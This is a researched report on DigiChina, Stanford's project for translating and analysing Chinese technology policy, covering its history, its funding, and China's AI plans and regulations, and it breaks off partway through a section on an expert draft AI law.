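# DigiChina: translating and analyzing Chinese digital and AI policy

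## What is DigiChina, and who does the work?

DigiChina is a project at Stanford University that translates Chinese technology policy documents into English and publishes specialists' commentary on them. It began in 2017 at New America, a think tank in Washington. Its subjects include artificial intelligence, data protection, cybersecurity and China's effort to depend less on foreign technology. Its editor-in-chief is Graham Webster, who once reported on technology from Beijing.

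The project exists because few people abroad read what the Chinese government publishes. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster recalled hearing in Washington that nobody can know China's technology policy because "It's all a secret." He replied that the political system is often opaque, but anyone who reads Chinese can find plenty of public material on what the government is thinking and planning. Tim Hwang, who ran a fund that gave DigiChina an early grant, similarly complained in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that foreign discussion of Chinese AI policy often went on "in a vacuum", without the primary documents.

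For years, Xi Jinping, China's top leader, gave his fullest statements on AI at Politburo study sessions, where the Communist Party's top leaders hear an expert on one subject. Outsiders get only a readout, the official summary, usually from the state news agency Xinhua, so translators can work only with what the authorities choose to release.

### Plans, laws, rules and drafts

How much a Chinese document matters depends heavily on who issued it, and its English title is a poor guide. The Legislation Law of 2000 sets out the basic scheme, and its latest amendments took effect on 15 March 2023, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023). The table follows the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) on who may make laws, regulations and rules, and China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) on how they rank. It also includes the other kinds of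 text that DigiChina's readers meet.

| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech or readout | Communist Party leadership | Signals priorities; no legal duty by itself |
| Plan | Often the State Council (the central government cabinet) or a ministry | Sets goals for officials and gives companies a steer |
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the constitution ranks higher |
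| Administrative regulation | The State Council, by an order that the premier signs | Binding; ranks below laws |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or agency, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and most public AI services | Binding; ranks below administrative regulations |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies, including TC260, the cybersecurity committee | Mandatory standards bind; recommended ones bind only where a rule or contract takes them up |
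| Draft for comment | The body writing the rule | None until the final version |

Most of the difficulty in classifying Chinese legal texts comes from their titles. A text with "measures" or "provisions" in its name may be an administrative regulation or a departmental rule. The Library of Congress advises researchers to check who signed it, since the premier signs administrative regulations and ministers sign departmental rules. A document signed by neither, often called a "notice" or an "opinion", is probably a "regulatory document". The Legislation Law does not cover these documents, so they should not have the force of law. The State Council issued the 2017 AI plan, which has targets to 2030, through a notice.

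Paul Triolo, a longtime contributor, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the 15th Five-Year Plan that such plans have long been "high-level guidance". In the same collection, Charles Sun of Yale described how that guidance affects companies. Subsidies and government purchasing make it cheaper to go along with the state's aims, so firms often do so before any rule requires it.

Xi does not dictate the rules, either. Matt Sheehan argued in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that top leaders sometimes give general guidance on priorities, but that China's system of AI governance did not come from their edicts. If Sheehan is right, a reader who follows only the leaders' speeches will miss much of how policy takes shape, and the drafts and ministry papers are worth translating.

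Since May 2018, the public has generally had 30 days to comment on proposed Chinese regulations and rules. A translation that appears within days lets foreign companies and researchers read a proposal while officials can still change it. On 12 April 2023, DigiChina sent newsletter subscribers its English version of China's draft rules on generative AI, about three months before the final text came out.

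### From New America to Stanford

DigiChina started as a side project. Webster and several others worked at different think tanks, consultancies and universities, and shared an interest in explaining Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to people who could not read them. Webster was then at Yale Law School, running "Track 2" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts and former officials. He later said he "was roped into" what became DigiChina. The group worked informally at first, then approached New America, whose Cybersecurity Initiative took it in.

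DigiChina published its first work in July 2017, the month the State Council issued the AI plan. A full English translation of the plan followed quickly. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from MIRI, an American AI safety institute, cites the translation with the date 1 August 2017 and lists Webster, Rogier Creemers, Triolo and Elsa Kania.

Two years later, New America (2019) announced on 6 June that DigiChina would become a joint effort with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance. Stanford launched the program the same day as part of its new Cyber Policy Center. Ian Wallace, who directed the Cybersecurity Initiative, said that DigiChina needed a university partner to achieve its potential.

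The full move to Stanford took until 2021, which is why some accounts date it to that year and others to 2019. Stanford has published all new DigiChina work since March 2021, and in October 2021 it republished the archive going back to 2017. New America told readers that month that any later revisions would appear only in the Stanford versions, so anyone citing an early translation from New America's site may be using an outdated copy.

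Accounts also conflict on where DigiChina sits within Stanford. An older description in Kooperation international's *DigiChina*, a German directory entry, places the host program in the Cyber Policy Center, and the footer of *Work*, the catalogue page on DigiChina's own site, still has that center's name and address. More recent biographies place the program in the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), including one that the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, NCUSCR (2026), used for a July event. Stanford CISAC also lists DigiChina among the program's projects on its own website, so CISAC is the best current answer. The difference seems to matter little, because the program has been the same throughout, both centers belong to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, and Andrew Grotto, who directed the program in 2019, still leads it, now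 with Colin Kahl.

### A small staff and a wide network

Creemers brought more existing material than the other founders. Creemers is a scholar of Chinese law who now teaches at Leiden University in the Netherlands, and had spent years building China Copyright and Media, a free online database of translated Chinese documents on media, intellectual property, ideology and technology. The database grew out of doctoral and postdoctoral research, and Creemers did most of the translating. According to DigiChina, it has more than 800 citations in academic papers and tens of thousands of visitors a year. DigiChina took over its texts about the internet and labels each with its origin. The rest stays online as an archive, with no new additions. Creemers also connected DigiChina to the Leiden Asia Centre, whose staff and student researchers have contributed work.

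Triolo and Kania worked with Webster and Creemers on the 2017 AI plan. Kania researched the Chinese military and new technology. Triolo, now an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, was still writing for DigiChina in March 2026, on chips, computing power and finance in the new five-year plan. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at New America, specializes in data governance and previously analyzed China's technology sector at the consultancy Eurasia Group. Sacks reported from Shanghai for DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference, visiting the exhibition floor and the smaller sessions on governing AI agents.

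Johanna Costigan both writes and edits. Costigan and Webster edited the March 2026 collection on the five-year plan, where Costigan's byline was "Independent Writer and Editor". By July it was "Editor-at-Large, DigiChina". The masthead in DigiChina's *People* lists only Costigan and Webster. The site also has a category for student editors. Tianyu Fang was one in early 2023 and wrote several newsletters with Webster.

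Nearly all the other contributors have jobs elsewhere. By mid-2018 the project had published work by 12 scholars from 10 organizations, and Hwang described its translators as volunteers. Stanford, in its introduction to the interview with Webster, later reported more than 80 translations and analyses, and Webster reported more than 40 contributors, including professors, students, and government and industry analysts. The interview is undated, but it must be from the second half of 2020, probably before the November election, because Webster spoke of a two-year grant that began in July 2020 and of not knowing whether Donald Trump or Joe Biden would be the next president. These later figures are six years old, so they are not a reliable guide to the project's present size.

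The Forums of March and July 2026, a more recent but partial sample of bylines, had 12 different contributors between them, from universities, think tanks such as the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, and consultancies that sell analysis of Chinese policy. One was Ben Murphy, who manages translation at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which runs its own translation program. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China adapted a July entry from the firm's newsletter. Other employers, in effect, pay for much of the expertise that DigiChina publishes. That keeps the project cheap, but its output depends on how much time busy contributors can spare.

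### Who pays

DigiChina received its first large grant in June 2018, when the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative gave it $250,000, mainly to enlarge the archive of translated documents. The initiative was a joint project of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, and Hwang was its executive director. The Ford Foundation later gave $350,000 for July 2020 to June 2022. Webster said at the time that this would "keep the lights on for two years", and that with more fundraising the project might hire more editors and researchers. The masthead lists two people, which suggests that any expansion was modest.

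Funding since then is harder to trace. DigiChina still names the Ford Foundation as its major funder, without giving an amount or a period. Ford later gave Stanford another $485,000, for September 2024 to August 2026, as core support for CISAC's work on the global implications of advanced technology in China. That subject is close to DigiChina's own, and DigiChina is now based at CISAC, so some of the money may well have reached it. But Ford does not mention DigiChina in its description of the grant, and the grant period has now ended.

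### What it publishes, and how often

The catalogue has two main categories, translation and analysis. A translation may cover a whole law or plan, or only excerpts. The first AI texts were the State Council's 2017 plan, a separate government plan for AI development through 2020, and parts of a white paper on AI standards. Analysis ranges from short articles to long reports. In 2020 Webster planned a database with the Chinese and English texts and background entries on institutions and legal concepts. Part of it exists as a "knowledge base" on the site. One entry is a topic guide to the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main data privacy law, with links to translations and commentary from successive stages of its drafting.

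The DigiChina Forum uses the network more than any other format. The editors choose a new document or event and invite specialists to respond, each in a few paragraphs under their own name. The editors sometimes add more replies after publication. The specialists don't have to agree, and in July 2026 two of them read Xi's conference speech differently. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute doubted that it showed concern about AI alignment as foreign safety researchers use the term, while Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" on safety. Readers get several informed interpretations quickly and have to choose between them. The Lexicon, a series on Chinese policy vocabulary, is slower and covers one term at a time.

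The newsletter has changed the most. In 2019 it was the *DigiChina Digest*, which the project produced with the Leiden Asia Centre. Tai and Webster (2019) compiled the June issue. Its successor, the *DigiChina Update*, had five issues between late January and mid-April 2023, some of which covered several developments. It then had one more issue in 2023, two in 2024 and two in the first five months of 2025, and most of these announced a single new publication. Webster also writes a separate newsletter, *Here It Comes*.

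DigiChina kept publishing after its newsletter thinned. It released a report on data barriers between the United States and China in March 2024, an essay on China's rules for sending data abroad that October, and a Forum on Xi's message to the Politburo about AI in spring 2025. A report on China's open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, followed in December 2025. In mid-2026, the DigiChina home page featured that report along with a Lexicon entry, a Forum, an essay, a preview of a study of the CAC, and the privacy-law guide, but no stand-alone translation. Editors choose what to feature, so this is weak evidence about total output, but it is consistent with a project that began by translating whole documents and now gives much of its attention to explaining them.

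## What has DigiChina shown about China's AI strategy?

DigiChina translated the full 2017 AI plan within two weeks of its release. The translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), let foreign readers check the targets behind the headlines about China leading the world. In the plan, the State Council set three deadlines, each with figures for the size of the industry in RMB, the Chinese currency.

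| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion | First norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion | Initial system of laws, and the ability to assess AI security |
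| 2030 | World-leading; China the "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion | More comprehensive system |

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan ranked the country second in the world for AI papers and patents, and first in voice and image recognition. But it also reported few major original results in basic theory or core algorithms, a gap in high-end chips, and far too few top researchers.

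They also wanted law to develop alongside the industry. They called for research on privacy and on civil and criminal liability, and for early safety rules on self-driving cars and service robots. A separate part of the plan covers "military-civilian integration", including the use of AI in command and defense equipment. A new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology became responsible for carrying out the plan.

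### Three readings of the plan

The translators published their analysis, *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), on the same day as the translation. They divided the analysis into three parts and came to noticeably different views.

Creemers read the plan as a legacy of central planning, in which officials identify one overriding national problem and derive a series of smaller ones from it. In his view, the AI plan was closer to a list for Santa and "not a moonshot," since it lacked the single clear goal of the Moon landing. It offered little on how to reach its goals beyond spending money, and some phrases were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. Creemers still expected considerable resources to follow, mostly for domestic problems such as health costs in an aging country and traffic in big cities, and he saw military modernization as one goal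 among many.

Triolo and Webster attributed the plan to a science ministry with waning influence, which had linked AI to nearly every other notable research program. They doubted that officials could lead AI development when companies held the data and could pay for the best people. They thought Chinese firms would probably be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, but perhaps not because of any government plan. However, they found the early attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted".

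Kania took the ambition more seriously and described an "extensive and detailed agenda" for "indigenous innovation", meaning technology that China develops for itself. Kania thought China might overtake the United States if the agenda had enough money and talent behind it. Kania also wrote the most about the armed forces, and expected them to use civilian advances, though not always easily.

Creemers and Kania disagreed about whether the plan was a wish list or a program, and about how much rivalry with other countries drove it. Triolo and Webster had a more basic doubt about whether the plan would make much difference.

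In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) described a government building on private investment that was already well under way. Their reading has held up well. Seven years later, MERICS (2025), a Berlin institute, found a similar division of labor: the state gives its heaviest support to chips, relies on big technology companies for software frameworks, and offers makers of AI models a favorable environment but less direct help.

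The science ministry got its office, with 15 other agencies taking part, but it was never the only influential agency. Triolo and Goodrich already considered the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, equally influential because it could hand out subsidies quickly. In December 2021, a party commission issued the plan that DigiChina translated as the *14th Five-Year Plan for National Informatization*, which covers the spread of digital technology through the economy and government. Creemers pointed out in DigiChina's accompanying Forum that the CAC had the main responsibility for this plan, with the NDRC in support.

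Kania was right about the drive for self-reliance. In April 2026 Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said Chinese AI must follow "the path of independent innovation" to withstand containment. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) linked this policy to the lack of imports of the Nvidia H200 chips that Chinese customers had ordered.

China has not overtaken the United States, though. In January 2026, senior figures at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu gave China only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). Panelists in the Institute for Security and Technology's *How China Builds AI Power* thought American chip controls had helped preserve the US lead at the frontier. Kania's military forecast is harder to check from public sources, but it identified a concern that became important in Washington.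 MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* names China's ambition to modernize its military with AI as a particular worry behind the chip controls.

Creemers's view also has support. When the State Council issued another AI plan in 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter, called it "comprehensive to the point of being overstretched", with a role for AI even in the methods of philosophical research. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) argued that China's domestic goals explain much of its behavior abroad, but its support is less independent than it looks because Creemers was at the center in 2017.

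It is unclear whether China has already met its 2030 target for the AI industry, though the industry targets should be the easiest to check. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, valued China's "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion RMB or more. Taken at face value, that figure meets the target four years early. But Xi did not define the category, which may well be broader than the "core AI industry" used in the 2017 target.

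### From broad aims to measurable ones

Ministries and local governments usually fill in the detail of a State Council plan. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued an action plan for 2018–2020, which Triolo and Kania translated the following month. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018) shows how far the ministry went in turning "world-leading" into numbers. By 2020:

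- facial recognition in complex, moving scenes should detect more than 97% of faces and identify more than 90% correctly;
- speech recognition in Chinese should average 96% accuracy across different settings;
- medical imaging systems should miss fewer than 1% of cases of common diseases, with false alarms under 5%.

A company or a local official can work toward figures like these, but the figures are less exact than they look. An accuracy rate means little without an agreed test, and the ministry was still calling for standard test data in the same document. Some other targets had no number, such as the goal that the range of smart home products be "significantly enriched".

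Precise targets also go out of date quickly. The ministry wanted chips that could run the mainstream neural networks of the day, and gave convolutional and recurrent networks as examples. Today's chatbots use a different design, the transformer, which researchers had introduced only that year.

### What the 2019 report found

By October 2019, when there was enough experience to compare with the plan, DigiChina had published its first special report, *AI Policy and China*, with work from 14 specialists. The introduction recalled the translators' three views and suggested that even those who wrote the plan might call their targets "educated guesses". The essays mostly examined obstacles to meeting the targets.

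In DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019), Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner found that China's AI industry depended on American technology. Most Chinese developers built their models with TensorFlow or PyTorch, free software from Google and Facebook. Baidu's alternative, PaddlePaddle, trailed them by a factor of three to ten on various measures of activity on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Chinese AI chips mostly ran models that were already trained, while training a model required Nvidia's processors or other American hardware. Basic research was also weak, partly because, by one estimate, almost three-quarters of the AI researchers that China trained ended up abroad.

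Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist, had argued that the big breakthrough in AI was over and that the winners would be those who applied it best. Laskai and Toner disagreed, because AI kept improving through a steady run of medium-sized advances from research labs. They also thought China's need for its own foundational technology depended on US policy. In April 2018 the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers, which persuaded many in China's AI industry that they needed their own. If the United States restricted access to more of its technology, Laskai and Toner wrote, Chinese researchers would have a reason to build their own "no matter the costs".

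That is roughly what has happened, and it has caused real difficulties. *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"* (Kam, 2026) listed hardware among the persistent constraints on Chinese firms. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) described an industry working around its shortage of computing power.

DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), by Benjamin Larsen, describes the state's bargain with large companies. In November 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu to run an open platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. By August 2019 there were 15 such companies. Each got official support and access to a valuable resource, such as public medical data for Tencent, and in return had to share data and software with smaller firms. The arrangement gave the companies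 a large part in setting technical standards, so Larsen saw them as partners in regulation as well as its targets. Larsen also thought that similar platforms would probably have appeared without central planning, which supports Triolo and Webster's original doubt.

The most pessimistic essay, DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020), has held up least well. Karman Lucero argued in it that governing AI takes room to experiment and make mistakes, while the party was tightening its control over agencies, courts and civil society. At least 15 central agencies with a history of infighting had helped draft the 2017 plan. Lucero warned that officials who feared a political mistake might find it safer to do nothing. Yet regulators went on to write a series of binding rules for AI, which Webster described as "robust" and coherent in an August 2025 interview, *Unpacking China's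 Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025). Lucero also worried about waste, and there is more evidence for that concern. The Jamestown Foundation has reported similar complaints from skeptics inside China, who see inefficient local projects and too little coordination.

### Two Politburo sessions

Plans show what the bureaucracy has agreed on. DigiChina has relied on Xi's rare extended remarks on AI to understand the leaders' own priorities.

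On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held its first study session on AI. Official media gave much less detail in English than in Chinese, so DigiChina translated the Chinese account. In the translation, *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi compares AI to the lead goose in a flock because of its effect on other technologies, and wants core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Most of the account is about growth, industry and public services. It covers risk briefly near the end, with a call for laws, ethical principles and AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable".

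The next session on AI came more than six years later, on 25 April 2025. This time CSET did the translation and DigiChina organized the commentary. According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi again pressed for self-reliance, especially in advanced chips and basic software. He also said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

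In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, specialists disagreed about how much of the message was new. Toner, by then at CSET, was struck by how little had changed. The readout did not mention large language models, generative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Even the guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, came from an older field, computer vision. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment focused more on the passage on risk, calling it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment" of safety concerns so far. Singer expected regulation to follow soon and thought Chinese advocates of AI safety were gaining influence, though they remained a minority.

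Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, took a position between the two. They noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that a full paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. But leaders had asked for controllable AI since 2018, and officials had already written similar emergency measures into other documents. They wrote that Xi had put existing priorities "under a stronger spotlight", but they weren't sure new rules would come any faster.

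Comparing the 2025 text with the 2018 readout suggests that Toner has the stronger case on technology and Singer on risk. The 2025 text doesn't show what the leaders were afraid of, because Xi named no specific danger.

The same silence also led to an argument over AGI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing believed it could win the contest with Washington by using AI across the economy, without racing for AGI. Costigan read the leadership as "tacitly supportive" of AGI if it proved useful and reasonably safe. Outside the Forum, Johnson (2025) went much further in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, calling AGI a top-priority project of the party. Johnson could point to a state-backed institute in Beijing that was founded in 2020 to pursue AGI.

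These claims can be reconciled, because a government can fund AGI research while putting most of its effort elsewhere. The evidence on spending and public discussion favors Loke's view. MERICS found less direct state support for models than for chips, and Webster told Hendrix that AI events in China have more talk of factories and power systems, and less of superintelligence, than American ones.

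### "Loss of control" in 2026

The full text of Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 was published the same day. Early news reports led with diplomacy. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) opened with Xi's call for a global effort and his objection to "overstretching" national security. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* points out a short phrase near the end of the speech, in which Xi spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control".

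Arcesati knew of no earlier case in which Xi had used the term "loss of control" about AI specifically, though he had used it in January at a study session on future technologies in general. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", but that word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic suppliers. "Loss of control" is closer to the idea of a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. Arcesati doubted that Xi shared the fears of foreign safety researchers, partly because of an essay that the party's main theory journal had published the day before. Its author was concerned with preserving human judgment and power broadly, which is quite different from fearing runaway superintelligence.

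Lu gave more weight to where safety came in the speech. Leaders used to leave it to the end, often in a single catch-all sentence, but Xi made it the second of his four main points. Lu argued that Chinese decision-makers could treat the safety of the most powerful models as a distant problem while their own models lagged. Now that those models are near the frontier, Lu said, China has to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a longer pattern that fits this account, in which policy since 2017 has swung between control and growth as China's view of its own technology and economy has changed.

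Neither Lu nor Schaefer claimed to know whether action would follow. Lu noted that China's requirements for the underlying models were still modest. The speech does show persistence, because Xi repeated his April 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency systems. Schaefer expected more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish, even though Xi had also restated China's support for open-source AI. If those tests and limits appear, they will be better evidence of a change than the phrase.

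### An offer to developing countries

Xi devoted much of the 2026 speech to international cooperation, a theme of China's AI policy for several years. In October 2023, he announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), lists "mutual respect, equality, and mutual benefit" among the initiative's principles.

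A longer action plan followed in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang presented it in Shanghai, along with a proposal for a world AI cooperation body, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Webster, who was at the conference, told Hendrix that the plan was "pretty fluffy", with no specific commitments from China and no other governments signed up, but that it might still indicate what China would try to do over the next few years. Only a year later, on the eve of the 2026 conference, governments signed the agreement to create the proposed body, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The UN secretary-general attended, but no major Western economy joined, according to Lingua Sinica. In the speech the next day, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years, and offered 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system.

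Costigan argued in DigiChina's Forum that officials in Washington would dismiss such promises but were not the intended audience. Most countries lack a leading AI lab and have some reason to fear being excluded, so an offer of help matters to them. Costigan doubted that China would put respect for other cultures ahead of its own politics, and gave Taiwan as the test. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, ethnic minority languages and traditional characters so that it depends less on Chinese technology, and Beijing is unlikely to welcome the project.

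Schaefer saw WAICO as China's bid to compete with the United States over the rules for AI and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. China's earlier attempts to set up similar organizations had not done especially well. Schaefer thought this offer was more attractive than most, since many governments can't afford the best American models and don't want to take rules from institutions they had no part in building. But Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before calling WAICO a success.

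## What has DigiChina shown about China's AI and data laws?

China does not have one general AI law. Companies there follow several narrower rules, which rest on three laws about networks and data:

- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires anyone who runs a network to protect it from attack and keep its logs for at least six months. Services such as messaging must also check users' real identities.
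- The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, has the state grade data by how much harm its loss or misuse could do, and requires holders of "important data" to guard it more closely.
- The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies to tell people what they collect, generally to get consent, and to take no more than a stated purpose needs.

The law firm Haynes Boone describes the three laws together as the core of China's data regulation. The agencies that write AI rules rank below the legislature, so they rely on these laws for authority and for most penalties, and cite all three in the first article of each rule. The agencies have little power of their own. Under the 2022 rule on algorithms, they can fine a company at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) where no higher law sets a penalty.

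### Recommendation algorithms and the registry

The algorithm rule took effect on 1 March 2022. According to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), it covers search filters, rankings, generated content and the systems that assign jobs to workers, as well as feeds of suggested videos.

Companies must explain to users in general terms how their algorithms work, and let them switch off personalized recommendations. They may not design algorithms that encourage addiction, or use a customer's shopping habits to charge an unfair price. Companies that use algorithms to assign work must protect workers' pay and rest. The same text also requires companies to promote "mainstream value orientations", so it combines consumer protection with censorship.

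The rule also created a public registry. Services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must file, roughly meaning those that could spread opinions or help people organize. The rule doesn't define either phrase, which leaves regulators a lot of discretion. A filing works like this:

1. Within 10 working days of launch, the company submits its name, the type of service and algorithm, the area of use, a self-assessment, and the information it proposes to make public.
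2. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its local office has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry.
3. The company displays the number on its site or app, with a link to the entry.

As written, the rule requires the provider to notify the regulator after launch, and the service needs a separate security assessment. The rule also separates the self-assessment from the information to be published, so people who consult the registry probably learn less than the regulator does.

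Webster listed the changes from the earlier draft. Three more agencies had joined the CAC in issuing the rules, and new articles dealt with fake news, monopolies and older users. Regulators had also removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", a change that readers could see only by comparing the two versions.

### Synthetic media

The next rule, in force since 10 January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning the use of AI to make or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. DigiChina translated only the draft, in *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). An editor's note refers readers to China Law Translate, another translation site, for the final version. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has a copy titled *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

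Providers must label content that could mislead the public, such as a swapped face, a cloned voice or a chatbot's imitation of a person, and nobody may remove the labels. Providers must also verify users' identities and prompt them to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. App stores have to check that a service has completed its assessment and filing.

The filing process is the same as for recommendation algorithms. The draft required every provider to file, but the final rule requires it only of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and of the companies that supply their technology. Anyone who read only DigiChina's page would therefore think that more companies have to file than do.

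### The generative AI rule, before and after

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, three months after the deep synthesis rule took effect. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a Forum on the draft, Sheehan pointed out that the draft and the deep synthesis rule covered almost the same technology. Regulators had written the deep synthesis rule with deepfakes in mind, and then ChatGPT made text the urgent problem. Sheehan thought this showed the weakness of writing a rule for each application. But it also showed a strength, because the CAC could move quickly by reusing the filing system.

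The final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The table compares the draft in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which uses China Law Translate's English translation.

| Subject | April draft | Final rule |
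|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public; development and use without a public service are exempt (Art. 2) |
| Training data | No content that infringes intellectual property; providers must be able to "ensure" that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | No infringement of intellectual property; providers must take "effective measures" to increase those qualities (Art. 7) |
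| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, suited to the type of service (Art. 4) |
| Correcting bad output | Filter it, and retrain or otherwise prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Act promptly, correct the model and report to regulators; no fixed deadline (Art. 14) |
| Assessment and filing | All public services, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that could influence opinion or mobilize people (Art. 17) |
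| Fine set by the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |

The change on accuracy matters most for a chatbot company. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, had explained that language models learn patterns and don't inherently distinguish truth from falsehood. A single false answer could therefore arguably have put a provider in breach of the draft. The final rule gives providers a defense if they have made a serious effort to reduce errors, although regulators still decide which efforts count as effective.

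The training data requirements changed in the same way, from guaranteeing results to making an effort to achieve them. Toner had called the draft's demand for accurate and diverse data "striking", and thought Chinese developers would probably struggle to build datasets large enough to keep up with foreign rivals. The softer wording eased some of that pressure. Developers still need lawful sources, and consent or another legal ground for using personal information. The change on intellectual property is harder to interpret. Providers no longer have to keep all infringing content out of their data, but they still must not infringe, and the rule doesn't settle whether training on copyrighted work is an infringement.

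Toner had noticed that the draft's stated scope included research, but nearly all its duties fell on providers. The final rule resolves this in favor of researchers. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan of the law firm Covington & Burling couldn't tell whether the draft covered foreign services. The final rule does cover them. A new Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which in practice could mean blocking them.

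The final rule kept some of the strict provisions. It still counts companies that offer their models to other businesses through a programming interface as providers, though Toner had doubted that they could sensibly be held responsible for everything those businesses' products generated. It also kept the political limits on content.

With both versions in English, a foreign reader can see that regulators gave way on several points that specialists had criticized. The texts don't show who persuaded them. The involvement of more agencies probably contributed. The CAC issued the draft alone, while seven agencies issued the final rule, including the state planning agency and the science ministry, which both have industries to promote.

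The comparison also helps explain why some of the Forum's forecasts were inaccurate. Chinese models got close to the frontier, as Lu said in 2026, so Toner's worry about data was at least too strong. Creemers expected Chinese services to be narrower and "task-specific", for example in cars and household appliances. But Chinese companies also released general-purpose models, including the open-weight ones that DigiChina later studied.

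Different translators produced the two English texts, so some differences in wording are not changes in the law. For example, "indigenous innovation" in the draft and "independent innovation" in the final rule translate the same Chinese phrase.

### A proposal for a single AI law

In mid-2023 the State Council announced that it would work toward a general AI law. That August, a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published its own proposal. DigiChina hosted an English translation organized by Concordia AI, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), with a warning that DigiChina's editors had not checked it.

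The scholars proposed a National AI Office and a "negative list" of risky products and services. Anyone developing or offering something on the list would need a permit, while most other providers would only have to file. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind many applications, would have to set up a supervisory body composed mainly of outsiders and publish a yearly report on social responsibility. The maximum fine would be 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, far above anything in the existing AI rules.

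Five specialists commented in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, and each of them concentrated on a different problem.

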